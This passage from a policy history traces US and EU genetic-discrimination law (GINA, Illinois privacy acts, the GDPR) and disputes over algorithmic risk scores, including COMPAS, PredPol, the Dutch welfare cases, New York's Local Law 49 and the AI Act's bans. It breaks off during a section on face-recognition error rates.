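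The Burlington Northern case was sudden and easy to understand, and one of the railway's workers testified to the Senate that July, but it did not become the focusing event that got a general law passed. In 2002 the BLET, a railway union, reported that the federal bills had made little or no progress in the past year. The Senate passed bills by 95 to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005, but the House of Representatives voted on neither. The US Chamber of Commerce and other employers' groups opposed the bills, arguing that existing law was enough and that a new one would invite lawsuits.

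Democrats won a majority in the House in November 2006, and the bill's longtime sponsor, Louise Slaughter, became chair of the committee that controls which bills reach the floor. The House passed the bill by 420 votes to 3 in April 2007 (Medical Xpress, *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act clears Senate*, 2008). The Senate approved an amended version a year later, the House accepted it by 414 to 1, and President Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) on 21 May 2008. The debate had lasted 13 years, according to NHGRI, the federal genome institute.

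The two workplace cases therefore explain little about the timing. The *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* cites the sickle cell laws, Norman-Bloodsaw and the sterilisation laws that states had adopted since 1907 in its findings, but it leaves out Burlington Northern. The genome project was probably more important than any of these laws and cases. It put the subject before Congress and gave researchers and drug companies a reason to support the bill, because patients who feared discrimination might refuse tests and stay out of studies.

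### What GINA bans and what it leaves out

GINA defines genetic information as the results of a person's genetic tests, the results of relatives' tests, and diseases that have appeared in relatives as distant as the fourth degree. The definition therefore includes ordinary family medical history. Health insurers may not require a genetic test, collect genetic information before someone enrols, or use it to decide eligibility or premiums. Employers may not use it to hire, fire, assign or promote people. They also may not ask for it or buy it, with a few exceptions such as voluntary wellness programmes and the monitoring of workers exposed to toxic substances.

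GINA's protection ends when the disease appears, so a woman with a gene that raises the risk of breast cancer must rely on other laws once she has the cancer. GINA also does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, as *Re-Examining Genetic Screening and Oral Contraceptives* notes. Florida closed this gap for its residents in 2020.

Congress also ruled out *disparate impact* claims, which challenge practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. An employer is therefore not liable under GINA if its software rejects people for traits associated with a gene without using genetic information. Congress ordered a commission to reconsider the exclusion of these claims after six years.

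### How common the problem was

The Senate committee conceded that it had "little evidence or documentation of actual discrimination in health insurance". One study it cited found almost no well-documented cases of insurers asking for or using the results of predictive tests.

Surveys of patients gave a different picture. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Discrimination* cites a 1996 study of 332 members of genetic support groups, 13% of whom said that an employer had refused to hire them or a relative, or had dismissed one of them, because of a genetic condition. In another study, 22% reported being refused health insurance. These figures are probably too high for the population as a whole, since people with a grievance may be more likely to join a support group or answer a survey. They also include people who were already ill. In the 1996 study, 21% of those who had a genetic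 condition themselves reported trouble at work, compared with 4% of the others.

In a 2000 survey by the American Management Association, seven of 2,133 employers said they did genetic testing. A year later, about 20% said they asked about family medical history, and 5.5% said they used it in decisions about staff. Some employers thought that any blood test was a genetic test, so even the small numbers are unreliable. Victims of genetic discrimination may also never learn why they were turned down. The adverse action notice was meant to solve the same problem in credit.

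Fear of genetic discrimination was much better documented than the discrimination itself. In one national survey, 63% of respondents said they would not take a genetic test if insurers or employers could see the result. When researchers offered a test to people at risk of hereditary colon cancer, 39% of those who refused gave worries about their health insurance as the main reason. Congress was legislating against discrimination that was rare but could spread, and against a fear that was already keeping people from getting tested.

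Workers have rarely used the law. The EEOC received 201 GINA complaints in fiscal 2010, a peak of 333 in 2013 and 2014, and 209 in 2019, when they made up about 0.3% of all complaints to the agency. The cases it has taken up have mostly concerned family medical history. Its first, in 2013, ended in a $50,000 settlement with a fabric distributor that had asked a job applicant about diseases in her family. The first jury verdict under GINA concerned a warehouse company near Atlanta that had taken DNA from two workers to find out who was leaving faeces in the building. Neither worker's DNA matched, and in 2015 the jury awarded them over $2 million, which legal limits later reduced.

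The numbers may be low because GINA deters employers or because few of them wanted the information. Lack of interest is probably the main reason, since employers rarely did genetic testing even before 2008. Deterrence is more plausible for questions about family history, which one in five employers used to ask.

### The dispute over genetic exceptionalism

*Genetic exceptionalism* is the view that genetic information is different enough from other health information to need its own rules. Sarata (2008) lists the usual reasons in *Genetic Exceptionalism*: genetic information can predict disease in a healthy person, identify an individual, reveal things about relatives and carry a stigma, and nobody can change their genes. Critics reply that other medical information has some of these features, such as the stigma attached to HIV status. Defenders answer that hardly any other information has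 all of them.

Patients may not agree that genes are special. In one study that Sarata describes, people with genetic conditions and people with other serious illnesses mostly wanted strong protection for all their health information. They thought that information about abortions, mental illness and drug use also needed special protection. The bioethicist Thomas Murray, who coined the term "genetic exceptionalism", argued that genetic information is special mainly because people treat it as mysterious. On this view, a separate law could strengthen the belief that genes are destiny. It could also be unfair, since two people may face equally serious illnesses but only one of those illnesses may have a genetic test.

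The best argument for a separate genetic law is that narrow bills attract more support. Clayton, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *The law of genetic privacy*, observe that this is largely why legislators keep passing genetic laws even though most commentators reject exceptionalism. They accept a weak genetic law as better than nothing only if, among other things, it clearly improves on existing law and does not delay a broader one. In health insurance, at least, GINA did not cause a long delay, because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibited health insurers from discriminating on any health ground. That made much of GINA's insurance provisions redundant. Congress has since passed neither a narrow nor a broad rule for life insurance.

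Employers argued that the ADA made a new law unnecessary. The EEOC had relied on the ADA to stop the railway's tests, but the ADA claims against the Berkeley laboratory failed because the Act allows employers to require a medical examination after a conditional job offer, so long as everyone in a similar position has one. The laboratory's workers could rely on the Constitution only because a public body ran it, so private employees would not have had that option. This is a good argument for a law on employers' medical tests, but it does not show that the law should cover only genetic ones. GINA would still allow an employer to run the laboratory's other two tests.

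Insurers had a separate objection, *adverse selection*. People who know they will develop a disease may buy a lot of coverage at the ordinary price, which raises costs for everyone else. Supporters of the bill replied that most Americans got health insurance through an employer's plan, in which healthy and unhealthy members share the cost. That reply is weaker for life insurance, which people more often buy for themselves, and this may have helped keep life insurance out of the bill. Some European countries compromise by letting life insurers ask for test results only for policies above a certain sum.

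Newer forms of prediction make it harder to separate genetic information from other health information. Rensink, Schermer and Bolt (2026), in *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks*, describe efforts to combine gene tests with brain scans, blood markers and clinical assessments to predict when a carrier of Huntington's disease will fall ill. They ask whether such a mixture still counts as genetic. GINA would cover the gene test, but an insurer could try to obtain a similar prediction from the other data alone.

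### Where genetic rules spread

Illinois has the closest link between a genetic law and a later rule on another technology. Its Genetic Information Privacy Act, which took effect in 1998, restricts the disclosure and use of genetic test results. In 2008 the state passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand and eye. The biometric act requires companies to protect this data at least as carefully as other sensitive information, and it names genetic markers and genetic test results as examples. Both acts let "any person aggrieved" sue for fixed damages, which later made the biometric act expensive for companies that used face recognition.

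Illinois's genetic privacy law probably did not cause its biometric privacy law. The bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, prompted the biometric law by leaving people wondering who would end up with their prints. The law's right to sue may not have come from genetics either, since Illinois already had a similar one in its AIDS confidentiality law of the 1980s. The biometric law does share an argument with genetic exceptionalism, because legislators wrote in its findings that people can change a social security number but not a fingerprint.

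In the EU, a ban on genetic discrimination became part of general law. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine prohibited discrimination on grounds of genetic heritage. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, prohibits discrimination based on "genetic features" as well as sex, race and disability, and its official explanations cite the convention as a source. Since the Charter became binding in 2009, it has applied to EU law on every subject, including AI.

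The 1995 Data Protection Directive gave extra protection to *special categories* of data, such as data on health, religion and political opinions, but did not name genetic or biometric data. The Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR added genetic data to the list, and the European Parliament added biometric data in 2014. This order suggests that adding genetic data led to adding biometric data. Under the final text, companies and public bodies may process either kind only under an exception, such as explicit consent. Biometric data are covered only when processed to identify a person uniquely. The European Court of Human Rights had already considered the two together in 2008, when it ruled that Britain could not keep the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of people never convicted of a crime.

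*International data-sharing norms* describes some geneticists' argument that existing general rules are enough for genetic data and that public squeamishness distorts rules written specifically for it. The GDPR did not settle the question, because it covers genetic data in a general law but lets member states add stricter conditions. The AI Act uses the GDPR's special categories of data, which include genetic data, in its rules on checking systems for bias. Annex III of the Act also lists AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, whatever data the system uses, so the Act reaches life insurance, which GINA does not cover.

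Most American rules stayed confined to genetics. GINA did not lead to a federal law on biometric data, on predictions from other health data or on automated decisions. Its main trace in AI legislation is the inclusion of genetic information in the list of protected characteristics in Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The best-known foreign counterpart, a Canadian law of 2017, covers life insurance but also applies only to genetic tests. *Epigenetic Discrimination* describes it as prohibiting almost anyone from requiring a genetic test as a condition of a contract.

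23andMe's bankruptcy had a similarly narrow effect. The company, which sold ancestry and health tests to consumers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the genetic data of about 15 million customers among its assets. California's attorney general urged customers to delete their data, and more than two dozen states went to court over the sale. HIPAA did not protect the data, since it covers doctors and insurers but not companies that sell tests directly to the public. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep its privacy policies.

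Texas passed a Genomic Act that June, but its main purpose is to keep residents' genetic data away from China and other countries that the United States treats as adversaries. In Congress, senators proposed amending bankruptcy law to protect genetic data, though the same problem arises whenever a failing company holds fingerprints or records of private conversations. Montana went further in 2025 by extending its genetic privacy law to data from devices that record brain activity, but its bill was already before the legislature when 23andMe failed.

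## Risk scores in policing, courts and welfare

By the 2010s, American judges and police forces and Dutch welfare offices were already acting on the kind of prediction that Congress had feared employers would make from genetic tests. Their software estimated who would commit another crime, where the next burglary would happen or which family might be committing benefit fraud. People rarely learned how the software had rated them, and they usually received nothing like the adverse action notice sent to rejected borrowers. Disputes over these systems influenced a New York City law and two parts of the EU's AI Act and, less directly, a bill in Congress.

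### COMPAS and its errors

COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant), combines a questionnaire with a scoring program. In Broward County, Florida, most people answered the questions when they arrived at the jail, and the county used the resulting scores, from 1 to 10, mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, made these scores a national issue. It compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old, received a high score, while Vernon Prater, a white man with earlier convictions for armed robbery, received a low one. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

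Two cases are weak evidence, so the reporters also tested the program on a larger group, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people with court records by name and date of birth, and counted anyone booked into jail for a new offence within two years as having reoffended. The main comparison covered 7,214 people and treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

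The program was correct about 61% of the time, and about equally often for black and white defendants, but its mistakes differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. A later paper, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that a mistake in how the reporters built their data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changed the error rates behind the accusation.

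Northpointe replied that the reporters had used the wrong test. It argued that a judge needs to know how likely a person with a high score is to reoffend, and that the score should mean the same thing whatever the person's race. COMPAS did well by that standard, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants it rated higher risk went on to reoffend. ProPublica did not dispute this and put the rate at about 60% for both groups.

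### Why the two tests conflict

Both sides' figures were correct. The company's test, *predictive parity*, requires that people rated high risk reoffend equally often in each group. ProPublica's test, *error rate balance*, requires that the groups have equal rates of false positives (people wrongly rated high risk) and false negatives (people wrongly rated low risk). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score generally cannot pass both tests when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

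The proof needs one equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The equation follows from counting people, as in this example of two invented groups of 1,000. The score has the same PPV (0.6) and the same FNR (0.35) in both groups.

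| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone rated high risk, if 60% of them reoffend | 542 | 433 |
| Rated high risk but did not reoffend | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the score rates more of its members high risk. In each group, 40% of the people rated high risk will not reoffend, so Group A has more wrong ratings spread over fewer non-reoffenders. A non-reoffender in Group A therefore has a 43% chance of being wrongly rated high risk, compared with 29% in Group B.

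A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to accept either more missed reoffenders in one group or a different cut-off for each race. Lowering Group A's rate to 29% with the same PPV would mean missing 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. With separate cut-offs, the same score would have different consequences for a black and a white defendant. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have passed both tests. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related result at about the same time.

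The proof does not show that COMPAS was fair. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a score's effect depends on how it is used. Unequal false positives mean that more innocent people in one group lose their freedom if a high score leads to detention, but they may do little harm if it leads to drug treatment or help with housing. The base rates are also open to question, because the study counted arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, part of the 12-point difference reflects policing.

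In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, but not to let the scores determine the sentence. It also required a written warning that the method was a trade secret and that some studies had found it disproportionately rated minority offenders as higher risk. Idaho passed a law in 2019 that opened pretrial risk tools to public inspection and barred their makers from claiming trade secrecy. Both the ruling and the law applied only to criminal justice.

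### Predictive policing

Police also use software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, a practice known as *predictive policing*. PredPol was the best-known program for forecasting locations. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with the technology site Gizmodo, a department sent PredPol an automatic feed of its crime reports and chose which crimes to forecast. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes to mark 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map for each shift. The company advised officers to spend their free time during the shift in those boxes.

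The company argued that its software could not discriminate because it used no data on race. Critics answered that crime reports depend partly on where police have been looking. Officers who patrol a neighbourhood find more crime there, the software then recommends more patrols, and the cycle repeats.

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this feedback loop on Oakland, California, using a version of the algorithm that PredPol's founders had published. Oakland's police had recorded drug crimes mostly in a few poor and largely non-white areas, although a national health survey implied that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Using these records, the algorithm would have sent officers back to the same areas and targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then simulated patrols that found 20% more crime wherever the software sent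 them, and the algorithm's crime predictions for those places kept rising.

Drug crime supports their argument best, because hardly anyone reports it and the records depend on police activity. PredPol said it advised against predicting drug crimes and relied on reports from victims, such as people whose cars had been stolen. The distinction is reasonable, but The Markup found four departments that had used PredPol to predict drug crimes anyway. Reports from victims are uneven too. Only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes were reported to the police in 2020, and white and wealthier victims of violent crime were less likely to report it.

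The Markup's audit was the first independent look at PredPol's recommendations across the country. A link on the Los Angeles police website led to unsecured files, from which the reporters took 5.9 million predictions made for 38 agencies between 2018 and 2021. PredPol generally predicted more crimes in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents, and more in poor areas than in rich ones. Some neighbourhoods had more than 11,000 predictions, while many others went years without one.

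Predictions may differ between neighbourhoods because crime does, so a difference alone is not evidence of bias. The reporters could not measure unreported crime, and almost no department would say whether officers had followed the predictions. But the company had reason to take the problem seriously, because in 2018 its founders had calculated that the algorithm would have targeted black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white ones, and they acknowledged the risk of a feedback loop. They also tested a version that targeted neighbourhoods more evenly but was less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive said it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

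The accuracy of the software was also doubtful. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found that fewer than 1 in 200 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of that year.

Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was based, was one of the company's first customers. The city's police chief stopped using the software in 2017, and in June 2020, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, the city council voted unanimously to make Santa Cruz the first American city to ban predictive policing. The council can approve exceptions for technology if evidence shows that it protects civil rights and does not perpetuate bias. The ordinance also restricted police use of face recognition, so the local controversy led to rules on a second technology,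 but they applied only to one city's government.

Programs that predict who will commit crimes affect individuals more directly than programs that predict where crimes will happen. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of likely future offenders and sent deputies to check on them more than 12,500 times, according to The Markup (2021), which cites reporting by the *Tampa Bay Times*. At least one in ten people on the list were minors, and many of those had only one or two arrests. American agencies still do similar work. A September 2026 post in Techdirt's *predictive policing* archive, citing the news site 404 Media, describes Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and then ask local police to stop drivers who are not suspected of a specific crime.

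### The Dutch welfare cases

Between roughly 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Officials could demand back everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families fell into debt, and some parents lost their jobs or homes. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice.

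Software was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model that learned from past cases to choose applications for manual checks, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. The officials doing the checks were not told why an application had scored highly. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. But parents had to repay either all of their benefit or none because of how officials and courts interpreted the law, and investigators had also targeted whole groups of parents without using a model. A ban on the software would have prevented some of the harm, but probably not most of it.

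SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate system, although accounts of the scandal sometimes confuse the two. It linked data from municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and others to detect fraud. A law in force from 2014 allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. If a person's data matched the risk model, the ministry issued a "risk report" identifying them as worth investigating. Police and prosecutors could request these reports. SyRI projects concentrated on particular neighbourhoods, including some in Rotterdam and Haarlem.

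A coalition of civil rights groups, two writers and a trade union federation sued the state. The Hague District Court (2020) held that the law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque to justify the intrusion on private life. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. The law did not require the government to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a report about them.

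The court declined to decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR, but it found that a report significantly affected a person's private life even if no penalty followed. The EU Court of Justice ruled similarly on credit scores in 2023. The government did not appeal. Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had supported the claimants. According to the American Society of International Law, he called the judgment a "clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems.

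### New York City's Local Law 49

New York City produced the first broad rule to come out of these disputes. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on algorithms that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. The bill would have required agencies to publish the source code and let the public test the systems. Vacca said that ProPublica's COMPAS investigation had inspired him, so the spillover from one controversy to a broader bill is unusually easy to document. AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical history by a research group that took part in the campaign, adds that Vacca had been unable to explain agencies' decisions to his constituents. Campaigners who were already fighting for transparency about police surveillance joined the effort.

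City officials objected that the bill was impractical, that disclosure would create security risks and that people would learn to game the systems. A second draft replaced the source code disclosure requirement with a public list of systems and a task force to study them. The final version dropped the list but kept the task force, and the council passed it by 47 votes to 0 in December 2017. It became Local Law 49 of 2018 without the mayor's signature.

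Local Law 49 dropped the earlier bill's duties and left only questions for a task force, which had 18 months to answer them. The questions were how people affected by an automated decision could get an explanation, how the city could find out whether a system disproportionately affected a protected group, and what the city should do for anyone harmed. They also covered what agencies should publish about their systems and whether they should archive them.

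The task force spent much of its time on what counted as an automated decision system. The law's definition covered any computerised algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions". The task force conceded that this could include an internet search or a spreadsheet that adds up a column (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). Some members wanted to keep the broad definition so that no important system escaped, while others feared that rules for every spreadsheet would be unworkable. The members never agreed on an alternative and proposed ranking systems by priority instead.

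The task force also lacked information and had no power to make agencies disclose it. In April 2019 its chairs told the council that it had not reviewed any of the systems the city used, and that the city did not plan to produce a list of them. AI Now was hardly neutral, since one of its founders sat on the task force, but the chairs' testimony supports its account. Members also disagreed about whether a new oversight office should be able to enforce rules, and their report recommended only what they could all accept.

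The November 2019 report recommended creating a central office to manage algorithms and checking internally for differences "in outcomes and differences in error" between groups. These are roughly the quantities at issue in the COMPAS dispute, but the report did not specify how large a difference would be acceptable or which kind should take priority. The mayor created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer on the same day. A week later, a council member introduced a bill requiring annual public reports on the tools that agencies used. It became law in 2022, giving New York a version of the list that it had removed from the 2017 bill.

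### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

In April 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The bill would have required the FTC to make large companies conduct *impact assessments* of high-risk automated decision systems. A company would describe the system, its data and its purpose, and study the risks of inaccurate, unfair or discriminatory decisions. It would then reasonably address any problems it found. The bill covered companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people, as well as data brokers.

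The link to risk scores is weaker here than in New York. The bill's sponsors cited Facebook's housing advertisements and a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it disadvantaged women. The idea of an impact assessment for algorithms already had several sources, including the GDPR's data protection assessments, older environmental law and a model for public agencies that AI Now published in 2018. The COMPAS dispute helped make algorithmic bias a subject for legislators, but the bill's provisions probably came from elsewhere.

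Because the bill relied on the FTC's authority over business, it also did not cover the courts, police forces and welfare offices whose scores had caused the disputes. It let companies decide whether to publish, whereas publication had been the whole purpose of Vacca's first draft. Later versions, introduced in 2022, 2023 and 2025, required companies to send summaries to the FTC and listed the important decisions they covered, such as those on jobs, housing and credit. Congress has passed none of them.

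### Simple models and the definition of AI

Most of the software in these disputes was simple by the standards of AI research. PredPol used three variables. The Dutch state told the court that SyRI compared records using a "simple decision tree", a series of yes-or-no questions. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which they described as using 137 pieces of information. equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 measured a person's needs and played no part in the risk score, which would make the score simpler than Dressel and Farid had described.

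This makes it hard to decide what an AI law should cover. A law that covers only advanced techniques would miss the systems that harmed people, while one that covers any computer-assisted decision would include the spreadsheets that concerned New York's task force. Local Law 49 and the Algorithmic Accountability Act both took the broader approach by covering "automated decision systems", a term that does not depend on the technique.

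The judges in the SyRI case did not have to decide whether the system was AI, because they based their ruling on its secrecy and its effect on people. They could not verify the claim that SyRI used a decision tree, because the state would not disclose the model. They accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning (a technique that learns patterns through many layers of calculation) at the time, but noted that the law would have permitted it.

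The EU started with a broad definition of AI and narrowed it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed statistical methods and hand-written expert systems alongside machine learning. Member states complained that this would cover ordinary software. The final Act requires a system to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. In February 2025, the Commission's guidelines on the definition also excluded some long-established uses of linear and logistic regression, the standard statistical methods for predicting an outcome from a few variables.

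The AI Act would therefore probably exclude a decision tree that civil servants wrote by hand and cover one that a computer had learned from past fraud cases. It would probably cover the Dutch childcare model, which learned from past cases. COMPAS is a harder case. Legislators plainly meant to regulate scores for reoffending, so it would be odd if the Act did not cover it, but a vendor could argue that a small regression formula is not AI. No court has decided the point. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a system is AI.

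### The ban on predicting crime from profiling

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified police assessments of a person's risk of offending or reoffending as high-risk, but did not ban crime prediction. In March 2022 a coalition of civil society groups led by Fair Trials, an organisation for defendants' rights, called for a ban. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators included one in their draft report the following month. The drafting history is better evidence of a spillover here than the recitals are, because a campaign about policing changed the text.

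The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the ban covered predictions about groups as well as individuals, administrative as well as criminal offences, and predictions based on a person's location or past crimes. Negotiations with the member states removed most of this and added the word "solely". The final version prohibits AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. It does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

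*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains how the Commission's guidelines interpret these limits. A police force cannot avoid the ban by adding a token piece of other information, because any additional element must be real, substantial and meaningful. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover predictions of administrative offences, or forecasts about areas made without profiling individuals. It sometimes covers private companies, such as banks that must screen customers for money laundering. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security.

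The ban would therefore reach few of the systems that led to it. PredPol forecast where crime would occur. COMPAS uses criminal history and informs a judge, so it would probably count as high-risk. SyRI and the childcare model were used to look for benefit fraud, much of which authorities treat as an administrative matter. The Pasco list comes closest to being banned, because it forecast individuals' future crimes. But it also drew on arrest records, and a court would have to decide whether these were enough to exempt it.

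The recital states that people in the EU should always be judged on their actual behaviour. It lists nationality, place of residence, number of children and debt among the characteristics that cannot justify a prediction on their own. Nationality recalls the Dutch scandal, which was recent when legislators were drafting, but the recital does not name any case.

Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, six months after it took effect, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans. It also described scattered supervision. Ireland's draft law, for instance, would divide responsibility for the bans among its central bank, workplace regulator, media regulator and data protection commission. There may have been no cases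 because police forces had few systems that met the narrow definition, or because nobody was looking for them.

Older laws have done more than the ban to restrict risk scores. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. OxRec supported probation officers' own assessments, so the ban would probably not have covered it.

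German police increasingly use software that searches and links their databases, including products from the American company Palantir. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) writes that such tools usually count as high-risk under the AI Act, and that the federal and state governments are writing their own rules for them, though the constitutional limits are still unclear in many respects. Because the Act's high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027, these national rules and the German constitution matter more for now.

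### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Act's other response to these disputes is the *fundamental rights impact assessment* in Article 27. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must write down how and how often it will use the system, whom the system may affect, what harm it could do and how people will supervise it. The body must also say what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Private providers of public services and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance have the same duty. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

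The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act did not require organisations using AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights. It placed most obligations on developers, but checking the product would not have stopped the Dutch tax authority from misusing a working model. The European Parliament added the assessment in 2023, probably drawing partly on Dutch experience. In 2021 the Dutch government published a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, which Utrecht University had developed. In 2022 the Dutch parliament passed a motion to make such assessments compulsory before public bodies used algorithms to make decisions about people. The Dutch and EU assessments cover the same main questions, though these also resemble the questions in the GDPR's data protection assessments.

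Negotiators weakened the Parliament's proposal. The Parliament's version would have applied to nearly everyone who used a high-risk system, asked them to involve representatives of the affected groups, and forbidden them to use a system if they could not come up with a plan to reduce its risks. The final text dropped all three provisions. A public body that identifies a serious danger must describe its countermeasures and notify the supervising authority, but Article 27 does not require it to get approval before using the system.

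Under the final Act, public bodies must also enter a summary of the assessment in a public EU database. Police, migration and border authorities register in a separate section closed to the public and do not have to include the summary. A resident of a neighbourhood like those SyRI targeted could therefore look up a summary of a welfare office's assessment of its fraud software, but not a summary of a police force's assessment of a program that predicts who will reoffend.

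## Facial recognition: city bans, a proposed moratorium and the EU's prohibitions

Santa Cruz's ordinance against predictive policing also restricted police use of face recognition, software that identifies people from pictures of their faces. By then San Francisco had banned city departments from using it, and the European Commission had considered a ban lasting several years but dropped the idea. Critics objected that the software made more mistakes with some people than with others, a problem that better software would fix. They also objected that it ends anonymity in public by letting cameras identify every passer-by, which becomes easier as the software improves.

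### Checking one face and searching a crowd

A face recognition program turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. It then calculates how similar two templates are and reports a match if the result is above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches but misses fewer true ones.

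*Verification* compares one face with one stored template, for example when a phone unlocks for its owner. *Identification* compares a face with every template in a database to find out whose it is. Police can do this after a crime, using a still from a security camera, or live, by checking everyone who passes a camera against a list of wanted people.

Mistakes have different consequences in the two tasks. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests these programs, said in an agency statement that a phone that fails to recognise its owner is a small nuisance because the owner can try again. A false match in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further investigation.

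Searches also involve many more comparisons. Suppose police scan 50,000 people at a station against a list of 1,000 wanted people, and the program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. It makes 50 million comparisons and raises about 50 false alarms. If five wanted people pass and the program spots all of them, only 5 of its 55 alerts are correct. Even a perfect program would have to scan the other 49,995 faces to find those five, so the surveillance complaint does not depend on error rates.

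### Gender Shades and later tests

The best-known evidence on errors concerns a third task, guessing a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so a program could score well overall and still do badly with everyone else. The researchers therefore assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by gender and by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use. The programs guessed the wrong gender at these rates:

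| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

For darker-skinned women, two of the programs had error rates closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to their own rates for white men. Averages by skin colour or gender alone would have hidden part of the problem, and *Intersectionality Goes Analytical* (2022) credits Buolamwini as one of the first to show such differences for combined groups. The companies responded quickly, and when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, the three programs' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study did not cover, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group.

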